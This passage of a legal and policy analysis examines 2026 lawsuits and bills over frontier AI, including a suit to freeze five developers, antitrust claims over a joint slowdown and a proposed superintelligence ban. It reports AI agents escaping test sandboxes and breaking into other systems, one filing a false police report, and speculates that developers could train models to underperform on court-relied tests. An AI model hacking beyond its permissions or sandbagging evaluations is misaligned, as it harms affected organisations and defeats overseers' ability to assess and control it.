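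A warning by one company's leader also isn't an admission by the others. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August that he expected AI to bring people more prosperity, health and freedom. If the nonprofits must prove that each company knew of the danger, their case against Meta could be noticeably weaker than their case against Anthropic, which has probably been the most open about its fears. That would be perverse, because it would encourage executives to keep quiet.

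The nonprofits also argue that the models are "black boxes" that their makers do not fully understand, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks the nonprofits too readily treat incomplete understanding as a lack of control. He argues that nobody can fully predict an aircraft or a medicine either, and society manages the risk. That is true, but a drug company tests a new medicine on thousands of patients, and a regulator reviews the results before anyone can sell it. AI developers have no comparable trial for loss of control, which could appear only when a model is capable enough to escape.

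### Lost money or property

Until 2004 practically anyone could sue under the UCL. Some lawyers abused it to extract settlements from small businesses, and voters responded by passing Proposition 64. Private plaintiffs now have to show that they lost money or property as a result of the practice they are suing over, so fear of extinction alone is not enough.

The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work, which may well be enough to let them sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), doctors objected to an insurer's policy on referring patients outside its network, and their association spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to it. The California Supreme Court held that staff time is a resource with economic value, and that an organization can sue if it spends such resources responding to an unfair practice that threatens its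 mission, though money spent on preparing the lawsuit doesn't count.

Heat Initiative and Public Citizen work on much more than advanced AI, so they can plausibly say that AI incidents pulled staff away from other work. The Alliance for Secure AI will find this harder to argue because dealing with AI risk is its ordinary work. The case can go ahead if even one of the four nonprofits has standing.

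Causation is a more serious difficulty. The doctors' association could link its staff's hours to one policy of one insurer. Hours that a nonprofit spent on the Hugging Face attack are a loss caused by OpenAI, not by Meta or Google. If the staff were responding to the general danger of future superintelligence, the companies will say that the nonprofits chose to spend the money and weren't forced to by any business practice. The nonprofits' best answer is records that connect particular work to particular incidents at each company.

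In federal court, the nonprofits would probably lose on standing. The US Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organization cannot "spend its way into standing" by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions. The companies might therefore want to move the case to federal court, but a federal court that lacks jurisdiction normally has to send a case back to state court, not dismiss it. The companies would also struggle to move the case in the first place, because the nonprofits sued under state law and a federal defense such as free speech is not a ground for removal. Defendants also normally cannot remove a case because the parties come from different states if any defendant is based in the state where the suit was filed, and four of these five developers have their headquarters in California.

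By early December 2026, news outlets had not reported any removal to federal court, formal response or ruling. Meta declined to comment on the day of the filing, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times. The nonprofits want an "immediate" injunction, but it is unclear whether they have filed a motion for a preliminary one. With such a motion, they would not get the presumption of public harm that California gives a government enforcing its own laws.

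### Economic policy in a courtroom

Even if the nonprofits have standing, a California judge may decline to hear a UCL claim that would require the court to set complex economic policy. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a health plan paid a hospital through a middleman, and the hospital lost money when the middleman went bankrupt. The hospital called this arrangement unfair, but the appeals court refused to decide because it would have had to work out how California should finance health care.

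A freeze on AI raises far larger economic questions. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the industry brought California $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Much of that money presumably depends on investors expecting better models. A judge has no good way to estimate what a freeze would do to schools and pensions that rely on the state's taxes, or how many useful discoveries it would delay.

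The nonprofits can reply that they are asking a narrower question. Judges routinely decide whether a company interfered with other people's property, and they hear pollution cases even when the factory is a major local employer. In *Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2010), an appeals court let a family sue a health plan that had refused to cover treatments for autism, because deciding whether the plan had broken a statute was ordinary judicial work. Judges are also less willing to decline a case when the plaintiff has no other way to get relief. The leading developers signed a White House accord on safety in September, but it is voluntary and, according to EconoTimes, has no mandatory timeline or sanctions.

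I expect this reply to work better for liability than for the remedy. A judge can find that an escaped agent created a nuisance without doing an economic analysis, but it is hard to see how a judge could freeze five companies without deciding how much progress in AI is worth.

### Harm that has not happened yet

The UCL lets a court stop someone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so the nonprofits can sue before the practice begins, but they must still show that it would be unlawful or unfair. California courts have been reluctant to treat fear as a nuisance. In *Koll-Irvine Center v. County of Orange* (1994), property owners near an airport sued over jet-fuel tanks that they feared would explode. The appeals court held that fear of a future injury was not enough for a private nuisance, and that the public nuisance claim failed because the owners' fear was no different in kind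 from everyone else's.

Courts elsewhere have been more receptive. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a toxic-waste site and dig up the waste, even though nobody had been hurt yet, because serious harm was highly probable. Justice Ryan would have accepted a lower probability where the possible harm was devastating. The nonprofits need the court to adopt his view, which is close to the German court's standard in the collider case, but it was a single judge's opinion in another state.

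The nonprofits have better evidence than the owners near the airport because they can point to incidents that have already happened. They cite agents that entered other people's systems, including a government health database and state vote-count data, according to Nagle, and one that filed a false report with the Philadelphia police. A judge could reasonably find that more such incidents are likely, but the risk of more break-ins would justify only an order against break-ins. The incidents all came from existing systems, which the freeze would leave running. To justify a ban on more capable systems, the nonprofits have to show that the danger grows with capability and that nothing short of a ban would contain it.

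California's attorney general disagrees with the nonprofits about whether developers can control these systems. Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in the same court four days later, also under the UCL and public nuisance law. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the Hugging Face attack entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If he is right, better sandboxes and monitoring could have prevented the attack. The nonprofits say there is "no reliable method" of controlling these systems, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, in which case better sandboxes would only postpone the problem.

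Bonta has an easier case than the nonprofits. He doesn't have to show lost money or property, and he can seek penalties of $2,500 for each violation. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Nuisance law requires weighing harm against social value, and Bonta chose to count only the value of unsafe testing, which is small. The nonprofits have to weigh the harm against the value of all future AI from five companies. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI objected that the state appeared to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. It can't make that objection to the nonprofits, who are suing five developers.

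### Are models speech?

The companies will probably argue that a freeze violates the First Amendment. They are most likely to cite *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, and the government required him to get an export license before publishing the source code online. The Ninth Circuit held, 2 to 1, that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly a tool rather than a form of expression.

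*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion for rehearing by a larger panel, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The judges had also limited their reasoning to source code, which people can read. A trained model consists mostly of billions of numbers that nobody can read in any ordinary sense, as the "black box" complaint itself implies.

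In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), California's Supreme Court considered an injunction against publishing a program for unlocking the encryption on DVDs. The justices agreed that the code was speech, but held that a court could forbid its publication if it really was a trade secret, because the purpose was to protect property and not to suppress a message. An appeals court later lifted the order because the code had already spread across the internet. The nonprofits can likewise argue that their freeze is not meant to suppress a message.

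They also have a useful precedent in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York officials wanted to close an adult bookstore as a nuisance because customers were using it for prostitution. The US Supreme Court saw no First Amendment problem, even though the order would stop the sale of books, because prostitution is not expression. Breaking into a server isn't expression either, so an order aimed at agents that hack would be fairly safe from a First Amendment objection.

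The objection is stronger for biological weapons, because much of the danger comes from the information people could get from a model. Stopping a model because people could learn from it how to make a pathogen looks more like stopping *The Progressive* from explaining the hydrogen bomb. The nonprofits plead both dangers, and the order they want doesn't distinguish between them. It would block a model that is better at writing poetry as well as one that is better at hacking, so a judge might find that it restricts much more speech than necessary.

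Courts have only begun to decide whether a model's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son killed himself. Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech, but she allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive information. The case settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a man who had used AI to make a parody video of Kamala Harris challenged a California law against election deepfakes, and a federal judge in the state blocked most of it. The two rulings are consistent if the First Amendment protects people who express themselves through AI but not necessarily everything the AI generates.

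Training is further from speech than release, because training a model does not yet communicate anything to anyone. Developers can answer that training is how they create what they later publish, and that the government can't ban printing presses by calling printing a form of conduct. I think the comparison is exaggerated, but no American appeals court appears to have ruled on it.

### What counts as "more capable"

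Suppose a company's best model on November 12 scores 80 on a test of hacking and 60 on a test of biology, and its next model scores 70 and 65. To determine whether the company had violated the freeze, a judge would have to decide which test matters more. The company could be in contempt of court because the new model is better at biology, even if it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking for safety.

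The word "systems" makes the order's scope even less clear. Hundreds of agents took part in the July attack, and a system of 700 agents can do things that one agent can't. If a company makes an old model ten times cheaper to run, it can run ten times as many copies for the same money. It can also give the model better tools. Either change could produce a more capable system without new training, and it's unclear whether the order would forbid that.

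A judge could instead limit the computing power used for training, which SB 53 uses to define a frontier model, because it is easier to count. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. If training became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a fixed limit would allow a model that would have needed nine times as much computation at the start. The judge would have to keep lowering the limit, using technical evidence that comes mostly from the companies.

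The baseline is also a problem, because each company's limit would be set by its best system on the filing date. If unreleased models count, the order would favor the company with the most powerful one, which the nonprofits presumably don't want. If only released models count, a company with a stronger unreleased model would have to stop using it. Companies would also have an incentive to understate what their new models can do, and perhaps to train models that do badly on the tests the court relies on.

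The ban on AI-directed research has a similar problem with borderline cases. An engineer might ask a model to design and run 200 experiments overnight, then approve the one it recommends. Whether the human or the AI directed that research depends on how carefully the engineer checked it, which outsiders can't tell from a log. A judge could forbid the clearest cases, such as an unattended system that trains its own successor, but companies could evade the order by adding a person to click a button.

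UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models* reports that Phil Aroneanu, who runs the lead plaintiff, told Al Jazeera a suspension has to define which work must stop, how anyone will verify compliance and what happens to violators. He thinks this requires government inspections and the authority to halt prohibited work. A court has no inspectors, but it can appoint an outside expert at the parties' expense, and federal judges have supervised whole prison systems this way for years. AI development would be harder to supervise because it changes every few months and violations are harder to recognize than an overcrowded cell.

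UA.News also reported that the suspension would last until the companies prove that the technology is under human control. That is more sensible than a permanent freeze, but the judge would need a test for control as well as one for capability. As in the Florida case, an order requiring specific safeguards would be much easier to write and enforce, but it would give the nonprofits much less than they asked for.

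### Developers outside the order

An injunction against the five developers the nonprofits sued would leave all others, including those in China, free to continue. Researchers and engineers who left Anthropic or OpenAI to found a new company could also continue the same work, as long as they weren't helping their old employer get around the order. Investors who had been waiting to put billions into the five would have a good reason to fund the new company instead.

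This is a weak legal defense. A factory can't keep poisoning a river just because other factories upstream do the same. The argument matters more when a judge weighs the benefits of the order, because the plaintiffs want to prevent a catastrophe, and humanity gains little if a different company causes the same one a year later. A less careful company might even make it more likely. But a year's delay could be valuable if researchers used it to learn how to control existing models, and competitors who copy the leaders would probably slow down too once they had less to copy.

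Aroneanu's group accepts that a court order would not be enough by itself. It argues that a pause would not weaken the United States against China if Washington negotiated a bilateral agreement and then an international one, and it has asked the new Congress to start with a freeze of its own. A judge in San Francisco cannot order any of these steps. The nonprofits' best argument for going to court anyway is that Congress could still be debating when the danger arrives. But until other countries agree, a judge would have to accept the drawbacks of restraining five American companies without knowing whether anyone else will stop.

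## The antitrust suit against a joint slowdown

Two months before the nonprofits asked a court to freeze AI development at five companies, customers sued four of those companies, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. Antitrust law usually treats an agreement among rivals to hold back as harmful to their customers. The plaintiffs are using it to challenge the alleged slowdown, although their own lawyer says that AI could kill everyone.

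### The statements of September 12

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI.

On September 12 Amodei went further and published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and third-party evaluations. He warned that within six to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. He also wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported. He knew antitrust law might be an obstacle, so he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver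 for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Altman added that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need an exemption or a new law to start work. Within days OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

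On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this lowers the value of a subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say most of the coordination happened on September 12 but that it began with the July statement.

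### Do public statements make an agreement?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A company that decides on its own to slow down does not violate Section 1, even if its rivals notice and do the same. The subscribers therefore have to show that the four companies agreed to slow down.

*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) is a bad precedent for the plaintiffs. Customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. They quoted a chief executive who had told a newspaper that competing in another company's territory might earn a quick dollar but would not be right. The Supreme Court dismissed the case before the customers could demand internal documents, because each company might have had its own reasons for staying in its territory.

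*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) is more useful to the subscribers. The manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and demanded that they make competing cinemas charge minimum ticket prices. Most of the restrictions he wanted soon appeared in the distributors' contracts. Nobody proved that the distributors had talked to each other, but the Court found a conspiracy because each had joined the plan knowing that it depended on the others.

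Amodei's essay looks a little like that letter, and the three replies look like acceptances. But the distributors went on to change their contracts, while news reports of the September statements mention no start date, no limit on computing power and no model that anyone agreed to postpone. Amodei's request for a waiver also suggests that he thought the companies still needed permission to negotiate. Lehane's remark may help the subscribers more than the public posts do, because private talks give rivals a chance to agree on details. But companies can discuss safety for weeks without promising each other to slow down.

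The companies also have the right to lobby together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that competitors don't violate the Sherman Act by jointly asking the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. That ruling probably protects much of the essay. The subscribers seem to have expected this defense, because they say they don't object to the companies seeking regulation or an antitrust exemption.

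### Outright condemnation or the rule of reason

If the subscribers prove an agreement, the judge must decide how to assess it. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, whatever their purpose, including those in which competitors fix prices, divide up customers or cut output. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
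2. The defendant shows that it also benefits competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff shows that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

The subscribers will probably describe a slowdown as a cut in output, but the comparison is imperfect. A carmaker that cuts output sells fewer cars, while a developer that delays its next model can keep selling the current one to everyone. In the closest precedent, the Justice Department accused American carmakers in 1969 of agreeing to hold back the development of smog-reducing equipment. They settled without admitting anything, so no court decided whether an agreement to slow down research is illegal in itself.

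A judge would more likely use the rule of reason, because courts hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement without studying its effects. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, several antitrust experts thought existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation. But one warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), for example, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, had packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with people who voted against approving a plastic alternative. The Supreme Court let the plastic manufacturer's antitrust verdict stand.

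### Professional Engineers

The most difficult precedent for the companies is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, and that badly designed bridges and buildings would endanger the public.

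Justice Stevens refused to consider whether this was true. Congress had already decided in favor of competition, he reasoned, so competitors could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Under the rule of reason, they could argue only about the agreement's effect on competition. He acknowledged that badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also cause serious harm, but wrote that judges cannot protect the public by "conferring monopoly privileges on the manufacturers". Anyone who thought competition was too dangerous in some industry had to ask Congress for an exception.

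The case for a joint slowdown is very similar to the engineers' argument in *Professional Engineers*, because the companies would be saying that competition makes them build models faster than they can secure them. In Posner's formula a large enough harm outweighs everything else, but under this ruling the judge may not weigh the harm at all, even if the danger is human extinction. One expert in the Chamber's survey thought the decision arguably prevents even the antitrust agencies from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition.

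The precedent is weaker against a narrow agreement. Stevens accepted that ethical rules can be lawful if they regulate and promote competition, and he noted that the engineers' ban covered simple and complicated projects alike. If the four companies agreed that every new model must pass the same test of whether it can be kept in its sandbox, they could argue that the test promotes competition by letting customers compare products on safety and making businesses more willing to buy AI. A general promise to slow down is much harder to defend this way. The companies might argue that a catastrophe would destroy their market, but the engineers could have made much the same argument about collapsing bridges.

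Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist agreed that the engineers' ban was illegal but thought Stevens had defined the rule of reason too narrowly. They wanted to leave room for professional rules that reduce competition somewhat and serve an important purpose. Their view, which the majority did not share, would help the AI companies.

### What a subscriber loses

The Clayton Act, a companion to the Sherman Act, lets people recover three times their losses when an antitrust violation harms their "business or property". In *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979) the Supreme Court held that consumers who pay too much because of price-fixing have suffered such harm. ChatGPT subscribers make a similar claim in *Bryant et al. v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), alleging that a restraint imposed by Microsoft inflated the price. The plaintiffs in the slowdown case complain instead that they will get less for their money.

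Suppose an agreement delays a better model by three months, and the improvement would have been worth $5 a month to the average subscriber, with no increase in price. Each subscriber loses $15, or $45 once damages are tripled, so ten million subscribers could recover $450 million. To reach that figure, a court would have to work out when the model would have appeared without the agreement, what the improvement was worth and whether the company would have raised its price.

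The subscribers also sued only six days after the essay, which left little time for the alleged agreement to make anyone's chatbot worse. They could seek an injunction instead of damages, because the Clayton Act allows one against a threatened loss. But they would have to show that the harm from the slowdown was imminent and certain enough, and Hunt's suit in Hawaii over the opposite danger failed on roughly that point.

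### Slowing down alone

The subscribers accept that each company may slow its own work for safety. They object to the companies agreeing to slow down together, a "shortcut" that they say "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". If all four companies hold back, none loses customers to a more careful or more capable rival. The subscribers also accept that the companies may seek safety rules from Congress, the White House or a federal agency, whose officials answer to the public.

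The reply is that a company that slows down alone will lose ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. The table gives made-up scores for two developers, A and B, with higher scores being better.

| | B slows down | B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A 8, B 8 | A 2, B 10 |
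| **A keeps going** | A 10, B 2 | A 4, B 4 |

A scores higher by continuing, whether B slows down (10 instead of 8) or continues (4 instead of 2). B is in the same position, so both continue and score 4, although both would prefer the 8 they would each get if both slowed down. The July statement acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

The risk of falling behind by slowing down alone explains why the companies want an agreement, but it can't justify one under antitrust law. Companies that want to raise prices have the same problem, since each would lose customers by raising its price alone, and the law is meant to keep them in that position. A joint slowdown differs from a price cartel only if it protects the public, and under *Professional Engineers* a judge can't consider whether it does.

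The claim that nobody can slow down alone is also too strong. OpenAI briefly paused some of its training without its rivals. Pachocki, quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards. A short pause to repair a sandbox is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a year of progress, so OpenAI's example is weak evidence about whether a company could sustain a long one.

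### The request for a waiver

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, responded to the idea a few days after the essay. He said that companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to the headline of a Law360 report by Koenig (2026). Some smaller competitors agreed. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that a small group of companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

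Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that on September 30 he repeated his refusal and said Congress should make developers pay for the harm their agents cause. Liability would put pressure on each company separately, which fits the subscribers' argument, but it would be of little use after a catastrophe that left nobody to sue.

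An informal waiver would not have given Amodei much protection. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter saying it does not intend to challenge a plan, and the FTC can give similar advice, but neither prevents customers from suing. Several experts told reporters that the agencies already allow companies to share information on cybersecurity. This permission would cover a warning about an escaped agent but not a promise to delay a model.

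The Defense Production Act gives the president a stronger power. If he finds a threat to national defense, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies, and those that follow it get a defense against antitrust suits. President Trump is unlikely to use this power to slow AI down, since he has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

Congress could grant a full exemption, and some members had proposed one before Amodei's essay. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, tried to add it to the annual defense bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. On July 23 they introduced it separately. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI in order to reduce listed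 risks, including loss of control and dangerous self-improvement. They would have to:

- notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing beforehand, specifying the risk and the scope of the restriction;
- prove, if anyone sued, that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial.

The attorney general could still seek an injunction against an agreement that violates antitrust law, and could defeat the exemption by showing that the agreement would probably increase the overall risk. The risk might increase if careful companies held back while a careless one moved ahead. Judges would then have to weigh dangers that they would otherwise have to ignore under *Professional Engineers*. The bill would also keep the companies' notices secret, so subscribers might never learn why a better model was late.

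The sponsors promoted the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese laboratories copying American models. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists Google and the Alliance for Secure AI among the bill's supporters. The Alliance later joined the suit to freeze Google and four other developers. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). Even if the bill passed, it would probably not cover the September statements, because it requires notice before the companies coordinate.

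As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the four companies have formally answered the subscribers' suit. They would normally begin by asking the judge to dismiss it, who would then have to decide whether an essay and three favorable replies plausibly amount to an agreement.

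## Congress and the White House: a proposed ban on superintelligence and its opponents

The subscribers who sued over the alleged slowdown accept that AI companies may ask Congress for safety rules. On September 23, 2026, five days after they sued, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill that went much further than the companies had. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development and make violations punishable by prison. A day earlier, President Trump had told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence.

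### What the bill would ban

The sponsors had announced their plan on September 3, and they changed their definition of superintelligence before publishing the bill. Sanders and Casar's summary accompanying the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's leading models arguably meet that definition. The sponsors' later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains.

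Even the later definition is broader than the usual one, which is AI that *far* exceeds the *best* humans at nearly all intellectual work. The later definition doesn't specify whether AI is compared with an average adult or a leading expert, and the choice could shift the date when AI meets it by several years.

A system would also count as superintelligence if it had "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". Even a specialized system might qualify if it could design a lethal enough virus. Nobody can safely test for this ability directly, so a regulator would have to infer it from lesser ones.

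The bill therefore also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe several of the six traits on its list. They include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
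- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and using it inside a company would count as deploying it. The Sanders–Casar rule would outlaw the capability itself, whereas SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have tested whether a model posed an unreasonable risk, so a developer could have pointed to its safeguards.

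### The pause, the department and the penalties

The pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53 and, by outside estimates, about half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in early 2023. The pause would therefore cover models much less powerful than today's best, although Casar said it would not stop all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

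Development could resume once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Developers would submit plans before starting work and get the department's approval before releasing a model to the public. The department, advised by a board of scientists, would monitor advanced systems throughout their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. It would also oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Creating a department and writing major regulations could easily take more than a year, so the temporary pause might be long.

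Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and ends its business for good.

To justify such severe measures, Sanders's office pointed to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and to similar incidents elsewhere. Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests, and a Meta model had hacked another company. The office also said the companies had promised to halt or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but that none had taken "meaningful steps" to keep those promises. That was unfair to OpenAI, which had stopped some of its training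 for two weeks in July.

Some employees of the companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Seven weeks later the Alliance joined the lawsuit seeking a freeze on five developers, which would still leave existing models on the market.

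Gary Marcus, the AI critic who commented on one of the early privacy suits, also agrees with part of the plan. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. But he opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. A pause would end once researchers knew how to control advanced AI, whereas under the ban even a superintelligence that everyone agreed was safe would stay illegal until Congress changed the law.

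Another objection concerns who would run the department. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion article on a conservative site, cites the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in the 2025 fiscal year as a reason to doubt the federal government's competence, though it concedes the loss doesn't prove an AI regulator would fail. Its warning about politicization is more persuasive. The president picks cabinet secretaries and can fire them at will. If the bill became law soon, Trump would choose who enforces a ban on a technology he has promised to encourage. A later president could use the same office to approve a friendly company's model and hold back a critic's.

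### Would the bill outlaw today's AI?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the list of traits would criminalize AI that companies already use. It relies on the sponsors' own press release, where they say that AI models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list, so if the sponsors are right, the leading developers would be breaking the law on the day it took effect.

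The bill's wording largely supports this reading. After the attack on Hugging Face, there is little dispute about hacking. The research trait is less clear, because "automate" could mean doing the entire job without people, which current models don't do. But a system that "greatly" accelerates research also qualifies. METR, the research group that reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Two years of progress in one is a great acceleration on most readings. The deception trait is broader still, since a chatbot that can bluff at poker can deceive a human.

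Casar could answer that this is intentional. He said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to replace humans in developing new AI. Reason also objects to banning systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, but the law already bans other dangerous things on that basis. Under federal law, possessing the smallpox virus without authorization is a crime even if nobody releases it.

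One problem with the bill is that a company could possess an illegal model for months without knowing. A laboratory can establish whether a vial contains smallpox, but developers learn what a model can do only by testing it, and users sometimes find abilities that the tests missed. The word "possess" also applies to many organizations besides developers. Read literally, it covers a hospital that downloaded a capable model to check its own network for security flaws.

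According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means ignoring a known, substantial risk. Punishing recklessness is harsh when the offense is so loosely defined. But if prosecutors had to prove intent, developers would have a reason not to test their models for the forbidden traits.

The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence may be the weakest part. The Constitution requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and almost any improvement in AI could eventually lead to it. The listed traits are clearer, and the sponsors could clarify them further by stating how much of a research project a model must complete without human help. They could also protect developers who report a forbidden trait and remove it under supervision.

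### Casar's narrower bill

In early November, a day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on November 11, he proposed a "skinny bill" that would prohibit it until people had better control of the situation. He called the bill a priority for the new Congress and thought it might win some Republican votes.

The narrower bill would deal with automated AI research, the process that could leave regulators the least time to react. In late November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that he was apparently reacting to an announcement by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who said he had worked with Claude to find a proof of the Riemann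 hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. If AI systems can speed up AI research as much as Wang expects, Congress, which meets for two years at a time, may not be able to keep up.

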